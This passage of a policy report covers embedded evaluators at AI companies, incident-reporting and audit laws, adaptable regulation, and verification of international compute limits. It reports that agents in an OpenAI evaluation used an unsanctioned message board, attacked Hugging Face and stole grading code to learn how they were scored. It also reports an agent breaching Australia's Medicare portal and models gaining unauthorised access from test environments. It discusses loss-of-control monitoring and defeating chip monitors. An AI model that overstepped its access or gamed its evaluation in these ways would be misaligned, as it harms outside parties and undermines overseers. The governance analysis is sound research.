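| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions; findings from conversations need its formal confirmation or separate evidence |
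| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce says it does not have the access an employee would have. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings.

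The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap. The board committee will learn what Transluce finds about such a model, but Transluce will not tell the public or any regulator.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry would be unwise to treat the team as a confidential channel. By contrast, the owner of a nuclear plant is not allowed to announce that an inspector has arrived.

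OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four organisations good choices and their questions important, but says the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. METR's part looks especially useful because it will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

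*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because publishing a flaw immediately would help attackers. But nobody can exploit a finding that a company has broken a safety promise, so delaying its publication mainly helps the company.

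### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic, which shows what outsiders can learn with unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of that period was before the October announcement of employee-like access.

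METR examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys, and held about 15 interviews. It also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that such dates put a model the company never released on the same timeline as its released models. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of what they could do.

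The estimate that the pace of progress has about doubled rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

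METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is a weaker guide to research that depends on judgement.

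These results matter for Anthropic's automated research threshold, which also involves a doubling of pace. The confidence interval extends well below and well above two, so the benchmark scores alone cannot show whether the company has crossed the threshold. At present, Anthropic's leaders decide what to do under that uncertainty.

Brinsa found that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report described AI's effect on research speed differently. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly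 two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but readers would have found it more reassuring than the private one.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, although METR could share its main conclusions about risk. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable because a detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace might help another do the same. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

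The table shows readers where evidence is missing, which limits how badly the redactions can mislead them. Readers still can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could check the analysis without making anything public, or a government office could receive the full version in confidence and check it, as bank supervisors do. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

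METR's earlier work suggests it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

But METR's freedom to publish has varied between agreements. In its September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. A right to redact is safer than a right to edit, because readers can see redactions but usually cannot tell when a sentence has been softened.

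### Duties to report incidents and undergo audits

Several governments already require a minimum level of monitoring. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares reporting deadlines in New York and California.

| Law | Duty | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
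| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year from 2028 | The auditor |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office |

New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A faster report helps only if the recipient can use it. A 72-hour report will often be incomplete because the company will still be investigating, but it lets a government warn other possible victims and preserve evidence. A 15-day report can explain the cause better, which is more useful to other developers. A law could require a short notice within three days and a fuller account later.

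The penalties are small. A first violation in New York carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company becomes a large developer. A company might accept the fine to delay a report that it expects to bring weeks of bad headlines.

The Illinois audit will cover practices that have not yet caused an incident. But if auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own published framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. The first audits are more than a year away.

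European officials have more power to follow up. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk in the EU. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model before deciding whether to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. But the panel's experts do not work inside AI companies, so they may have little basis for an alert until a model is public or someone sends them evidence.

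### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. The agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. On 19 July five agents also interfered with OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal.

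Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in because it happened much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator could have caught it only by seeing the agents' records while the test was running, or by finding beforehand that the agents were poorly isolated. Six weeks of access to selected transcripts from earlier runs would probably not have been enough.

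California's reporting law, SB 53, might not have covered the event. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This fourth kind excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to draw out.

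The unsanctioned message board and the interference with OpenAI's computers might meet the last definition. OpenAI could reply that secret communication is not necessarily deception, or that the agents were being tested on their hacking ability. The state could answer that nobody had designed the test to make agents attack Hugging Face. Reasonable people could disagree, but a company's lawyers would have to decide within 15 days, and they would have an obvious reason to conclude that the incident did not meet the definition.

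New York's original RAISE Act would have fitted the case better. It covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The version that replaced it follows California's approach more closely. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, within five days. OpenAI has signed it, but the AI Act mainly governs models on the European market, so it is less clear whether the requirement applies to an unreleased model in an internal test.

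California nonetheless sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but only long after the event.

### The Australian Medicare breach

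In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, not when the incident happens. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, a regulator would have learned of it almost three months earlier under a 72-hour rule that covered it. If the company found the breach only in September, no deadline would have helped, and the failure was in its monitoring. The breach was one of 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by 16 October. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI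 incidents* (October 2026) reports that most of them dated from May or June.

The American laws would have done little for Australia even with perfect compliance. The breach caused no known injury, so it would probably not count as a critical safety incident. If it did, the report would go to an office in California, which may share it with other American authorities but has no duty to tell a foreign government. Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a serious breach, but that organisation may not know that anyone has broken in.

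One remedy is to require a developer that finds its agent has entered someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within a few days, wherever the owner is and however small the damage. The duty would not depend on whether the incident posed a catastrophic risk, which would leave less room for legal dispute. It would also cover the four cases in which, according to Mascellino, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments.

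Regulators also need to hear about failures that happened to do no harm. American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent NASA confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and those who report promptly usually escape a penalty for unintentional mistakes. AI companies might report more freely under a similar arrangement. But a company could abuse broad immunity by reporting a fault and then carrying on as before, so the protection should probably cover a first honest report but not a failure to fix the problem.

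### Money, staff and independence

A monitor that depends on the company it examines may be reluctant to criticise it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and equipment. Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

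Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture's yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so it can afford to lose Anthropic as a client. But it also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to bring Claude to large organisations. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. At OpenAI, Goodfire will mainly help the company's researchers find and fix faults in training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

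Companies can fund their regulator without destroying its independence. Nuclear plants pay most of their regulator's costs, but Congress sets the rules for the fees and a plant cannot choose another inspector. A levy on all frontier AI companies, with a public body assigning evaluators, would work the same way. It would still need safeguards against the problem seen with Washington Mutual, which supplied a large share of its regulator's income. With only about five frontier companies, each might supply a fifth of the regulator's income.

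Money alone would not provide enough qualified evaluators. METR's assessment took about six months of one person's work. The people best able to judge a frontier training run can usually earn far more by joining the company running it, and an evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

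Evaluators also cannot read every record of agents' work. If misconduct appears in one of every 100,000 records, a team that reads 1,000 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. The team must therefore rely on automated monitors to pick out suspicious records, and must test those monitors before trusting them. METR and OpenAI have carried out one such exercise and provisionally agreed on another.

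An evaluator that works inside several companies can compare them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the overall risk at each company and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. But an evaluator that knows two rivals' secrets has to keep each company's secrets from the other, and companies may redact more if they fear a leak. If every company chose METR, its blind spots would also affect the evaluation of every company.

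Some monitoring does not need a company's permission. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. Their paper, *Signals in the Noise*, recommends collecting conversations that users have shared publicly, looking for unexpected connections between AI systems and outside computers, and comparing what an AI system reports to its operators with what it does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used shared conversations to document hundreds of incidents.

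Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot use public information to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence is in company records. An outside observer might have noticed strange traffic to Hugging Face but could not have seen the agents' message board. Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body independent of AI companies, and rank lasting funding from outside the industry above every other structural reform.

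Their most promising source of evidence is traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent has to contact one of them whenever it needs such a model to reason. Monitoring this traffic would not work for an agent that runs on its own hardware. It would also require cooperation from the cloud companies, which are not neutral. Google builds frontier models, Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI.

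## Rules that are revised as the technology changes

Monitoring may show that a rule no longer covers the models it was written for. If only a new law can correct the rule, the correction may take years. Members of Congress took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduce it. *Congress moves at tech pace* called that fast, but the bill was still not law in December. Legislators can avoid needing a new law for each correction by deciding in advance how a rule may change.

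| Method | Who acts | How long it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | An agency, within limits set by the legislature | Months | The agency never uses the power, or a court strikes the change down |
| Scheduled review | Officials recommend and the legislature decides | A year or more | The legislature ignores the report |
| Expiry date | Nobody, unless the legislature renews the rule | Fixed in advance | A useful rule lapses |
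| Outside standard | A standards body or another government | Often years | The standard is late, or too weak |
| Automatic trigger | The company measures and the regulator checks | Days or weeks | The measure stops tracking the danger |

### The Commission's power over the EU threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk without a new law, and requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

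The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation* describes the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The change takes effect after three months if neither objects, or sooner if both say they will not. Either can extend this period by three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although changes already in force would remain.

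The AI Act took about three years to pass, so even six months is quick. But the Commission has to start the process, and it decides for itself when a change is necessary. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the official text of July 2026.

The Commission also cannot update every part of the AI Act that might go out of date, because the EU's treaties let legislators delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and that the Commission has no power to change this. The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, but only new legislation could replace it with a test based on a company's spending.

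### California's yearly review

An early version of California's SB 53 would also have let the state's attorney general issue regulations changing which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and replaced it with a yearly report.

California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the department must take advice from companies, academics and the open-source community, and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. Only the legislature can adopt the changes. An ordinary California bill takes effect in the January after it passes, so a recommendation made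 in January 2027 would probably not change the law until January 2028.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, shows how quickly a number in a statute can go out of date. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 reasoning model. If SB 1047 had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that legislators probably had a good reason for writing a fixed threshold into the bill, because they wanted to assure start-ups that the law would not cover them.

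Proposals differ on how often rules should be reviewed. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests every three or six months. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have governments review their limit at least once a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues schedules its first review conference after three years but acknowledges that this may be too long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by about a quarter in three months and 27-fold in three years. Quarterly reviews would keep the limit much closer to the level of capability it was originally set to allow, but a large training run can take longer than three months, so the rules might change during one.

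### Expiry dates

A rule with an expiry date ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

Expiry dates can also limit the harm from a law that prevents regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft Great American AI Act would take away states' power to regulate AI model development for three years. States would then get it back if Congress had not agreed on federal rules. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed that proposal partly because Congress passes so few laws (only 27 in 2023) that it would have been unlikely to correct a mistake.

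*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a fixed end date for an international limit on AI as simple and easy to verify. But a fixed date would encourage an overhang, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments. Finke therefore recommends using the fixed period to set up a new organisation, which would then specify the conditions for safely resuming development. Negotiators would have little precedent to follow, because none of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed contains specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

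### Standards kept outside the statute

Legislators can also require companies to follow a standard that someone else writes and updates. Under SB 53, large developers must explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks. A new standard therefore affects developers without any change to the law, though they have considerable freedom in how they respond.

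SB 53 has a stronger provision for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. If federal officials later weaken their standard so that it no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw its permission, though companies can keep using the weaker standard until it does.

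The main practical risk is delay. Unfinished European standards, for example, held up the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Standards bodies also depend heavily on experts from the industry, because few other people know enough to write standards or have an employer willing to pay for their time.

### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark would leave even more detail outside the statute. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and on the quality of their methods, which they could revise without waiting for the legislature. The government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

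Amodei wants outside tests, which he says could be organised through a competitive market of verifiers or a government agency. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, supports such a market in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

Competition could instead make the regulators more lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave many bad investments top ratings. Licensing is meant to prevent this, but the government would have to detect a lenient regulator before a disaster. Suppose two regulators have three clients each. One keeps each client's yearly risk of a serious incident at 1%, and the other allows 5%. The first has a 97% chance of a year without incidents and the second 86%, so the government would usually see no difference between them. It would have to judge them by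 something it can measure more often, such as how many planted faults they find.

Winter and Bullock like the idea but observe that it still needs a competent, well-funded government office to supervise the private regulators. With only about five frontier companies, supervising the regulators might take nearly as much expertise as examining the companies directly.

### A trigger from measurement to duty

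The EU's compute threshold is also a trigger, so a company that plans a training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. While the Commission considers any objection, the company keeps those duties but can continue training. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must reject an objection that the company has not adequately supported.

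A stricter law might use the same trigger but let a regulator decide whether the run may go ahead. The default would then matter much more. Suppose the run takes 90 days and the regulator needs 120 days to decide.

| Default | Training starts | Training ends | What a refusal on day 120 would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development continues | Day 0 | Day 90 | Use of a model that has been finished for 30 days |
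| Development waits for the decision | Day 120 | Day 210 | The whole run |
| Development waits for at most 60 days | Day 60 | Day 150 | The last 30 days of the run |

If the regulator is understaffed and needs 300 days, the second default delays a safe model by ten months. Under the first default, a dangerous model could help build its successors for seven months before the regulator refused permission. The 60-day limit would no longer help much, because the company would have a finished model five months before the decision.

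The default also affects how the company behaves, because the company has good reason to send complete evidence at once if it has to wait, but gains from every unanswered question if it can carry on. The EU's approach makes the company take precautions during the dispute without losing time, which is a reasonable compromise for moderate risks but would be a poor one if the training itself were dangerous.

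Legislators could also make a threshold fall automatically. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that fell threefold every year would be 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after three years. If training efficiency had improved only twofold a year, the threshold would be 3.4 times too low to match the original capability. If efficiency had improved fivefold a year, it would be 4.6 times too high. Officials would still have to correct the schedule from time to time, but the rule would no longer weaken every year they did nothing.

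### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. They soon tightened the limit, requiring richer countries to stop using CFCs by 1996 except for a few essential uses.

Governments could move this quickly because they had agreed that they could change the limits without ratifying a new treaty each time. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), all parties receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they vote. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

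The two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. An amendment published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat replaced that test with the two separate majorities, so neither group could impose stricter limits on the other.

According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the parties adopted several adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most took effect on 5 August 1996. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, this round took about 14 months. At the recent rate, AI agents' time horizon would grow about 16-fold in that time.

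Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties spent six years discussing HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, and another year formally negotiating before they agreed in 2016 to include them (Birmpili, 2018, *Montreal Protocol at 30*). The amendment took effect in 2019. An AI treaty with the same structure would let governments lower a limit on training compute fairly quickly. But if companies began to get dangerous capabilities from inference compute instead, and the treaty did not cover it, governments would need a slower amendment.

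Birmpili, who worked at the treaty's secretariat, credits its success to several things besides the voting rule. Permanent panels of experts reviewed the evidence, and the parties set clear targets and dates. Developing countries received more than $3.8 billion to adopt new technology. Countries that missed a target got help before punishment, and parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. Domestic law also mattered. In the United States, the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule whenever the parties sped up theirs.

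Substitutes made tighter limits easier to meet. A refrigerator manufacturer could switch to another coolant and keep selling refrigerators, but a company that wants the most capable AI model has no substitute for it. Governments that lowered an AI limit would be asking for a larger sacrifice, so a good voting procedure might not be enough to secure the votes.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

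Winter and Bullock use the term "radical optionality" for building a government's capacity to regulate AI before deciding how to regulate it. They would avoid strict rules for now because, they argue, governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But Winter and Bullock also think a regulator needs years to hire experts and learn to handle secret information, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late to respond well.

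They want governments to require reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard against theft, and pay enough to attract experts. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They would accept almost any cost to taxpayers. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they would consider it worthwhile because so much is at stake.

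Nearly every proposal for governing AI, from waiting periods to a worldwide halt, needs officials who understand the models, so there is a strong argument for building capacity. It is less clear that binding rules should wait, and Amodei no longer thinks they should. Winter and Bullock allow for such a change of view because they accept that preparation may stop being enough. By July, Bullock was calling the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, although he opposed it as written because it would override so many state laws.

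Regulators might also develop capacity too late. If a regulator needs three years to become competent and AI becomes uncontrollable in two, the government will be unable to use the options it kept open. Someone who expects progress that fast has reason to prefer a crude limit now.

A capable government could also misuse its powers, so Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list. They believe the US government has already abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Testing and reporting are harder to abuse, but they do not by themselves let a government stop anything.

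### Speed against certainty and control

A company that reserves processors a year ahead needs to know which rules will apply when training begins. Regulators can protect its plans by applying a new threshold only to training runs that start after a set date. But other companies may then rush to start before that date, so a long notice period could bring forward the training that regulators wanted to examine.

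Flexible rules also give more power to unelected officials. The EU limits this problem by letting Parliament or the Council block each change, which delays each change by three to six months. California kept the decision with elected legislators and accepted a longer delay. A legislature could also set a range in advance, for example by letting an agency raise or lower a threshold by up to a factor of ten and requiring a vote for any larger change.

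Such limits would help an American agency in court. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An agency that capped training compute under a general instruction to keep AI safe would probably lose a legal challenge. It would have a much better chance if Congress had named the threshold, the range and the factors to consider. In 2025 the Court upheld an agency's power to set charges on telephone companies because Congress had given it enough guidance.

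An agency that can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it just as quickly. The Commission could raise the EU's compute threshold, as France and Germany want, by the same procedure it would use to lower it. Legislators could let an agency tighten a limit alone but require their own approval to loosen it. If the agency then set the limit too low by mistake, companies might have to comply with it for years.

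To keep their draft treaty from being loosened, Scher and colleagues would require consensus among the members of its Executive Council. But if the council also needs consensus to lower a compute limit, a single member can block the change. The limit would then weaken as training methods improved, even though no one had voted to loosen it.

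## Verifying limits across countries

A government that holds back its own AI companies for years gives foreign rivals time to catch up. Lifland thinks that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. A lasting limit would therefore have to cover both countries, and each would want proof that the other was complying.

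If the limit applied to training compute, each state would need to know that its rival had declared nearly all of its AI chips and was not using them for banned training. It would also need some assurance that no secret laboratory was learning to train powerful models with very few chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to check, because frontier developers need it and governments can track the hardware or change its design.

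| Step | What it can show | State in December 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production records | How many chips a factory made and who bought them | Companies keep records, but there is no international register | Smuggled chips, and factories outside the system |
| Chip location | Roughly where a chip is | Optional software and prototypes | Older chips, and chips that stay offline |
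| Data centre inspection | How many chips a site holds | Possible now, but no treaty provides for it | Undeclared and military sites |
| Workload checks | Whether declared chips are doing banned training | Mostly prototypes | Tampering, and training that resembles ordinary use |
| Intelligence gathering | Signs of secret sites and projects | In use | Small projects with few people |

### From the factory to the data centre

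Verification would start at the few plants that make nearly all high-end AI chips. An inspector could compare the silicon wafers entering a plant with the working chips leaving it, then use serial numbers to track each chip to its buyer. Chips already sold are harder to trace, especially if they were smuggled.

A chip can help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a built-in secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is within 100*t* km of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China. The test does not show which building the chip is in.

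Nvidia has announced optional software that reports a chip's location, but customers who want to hide where their chips are can leave it off. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) wants governments to require a permanent version, so that new chips work only if they can prove their location. Barnett is a researcher at MIRI, which drafted the treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

Inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if states let them in, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. They would count the chips and install seals and cameras. Large undeclared sites would be hard to hide. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Sixteen chips need only about 22 kilowatts, and a satellite could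 not distinguish their building from any other.

### What the chips are doing

Most proposed limits would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use. In conventional training, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data at every step, whereas copies of a finished model can answer questions independently. A device attached to the network cables could detect the difference.

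Inspectors could also keep a frozen copy of an approved model and rerun a random sample of its recorded jobs. If the software is set up for it, the same input should produce exactly the same output. If 1% of the records were false, rerunning 300 jobs would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. A sealed computer that both countries had examined could do the reruns and report only whether the results matched, which would protect company secrets.

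Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because much of its computation consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. The monitoring devices would also have to withstand attacks by the state that owned the building they were in. If nobody trusted the devices, Barnett says, states might have to switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips had no power. People would then lose access to existing models as well.

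Intelligence agencies would look for whatever a state had not declared. They already have satellites, informants and intercepted communications, and inspectors could add regular interviews with AI researchers. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing. Recruitment would no longer be a clue if AI could do the research. An agency may also refuse to reveal how it learned of a violation, which makes the accusation easy to deny.

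### Why the rules would have to tighten

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker and harder to verify as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train. The table shows when fewer of the same chips could train it in the same time.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 1,000 chips | 16 chips | 1 chip |
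|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.0 years | 10.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 3.8 years | 5.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |

Inspectors could concentrate on huge data centres at first, but would later have to find much smaller groups of chips, and eventually single chips. Better chips would make this happen sooner, as would better distributed training, in which many small clusters in different places train one model together. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled developer might disguise the traffic. Barnett therefore thinks that any limit lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

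Nuclear inspectors can measure missing material against a stable figure, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. AI inspectors would have no such figure. The comparison holds better for undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret uranium enrichment programme during the same period that they were routinely checking its declared material. The agency later gained wider rights of access in countries that accepted a new protocol. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need such rights from the start.

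### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett's main question is whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could make this much harder or impossible.

| Group | Developments | How hard they are to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips spread too widely; new factories escape tracking; someone defeats the monitors | Difficult, except for defeated monitors |
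| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including heavier use of inference; distributed training; failed research restrictions | Almost impossible for algorithms and new methods, difficult for the other two |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence on AI; company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement; geopolitical change | Difficult for dependence and geopolitical change, otherwise reversible |

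The argument depends on models being much easier to run than to train. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The files of the largest open models total about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. If a developer released a dangerous model, governments would have to watch small computers all over the world.

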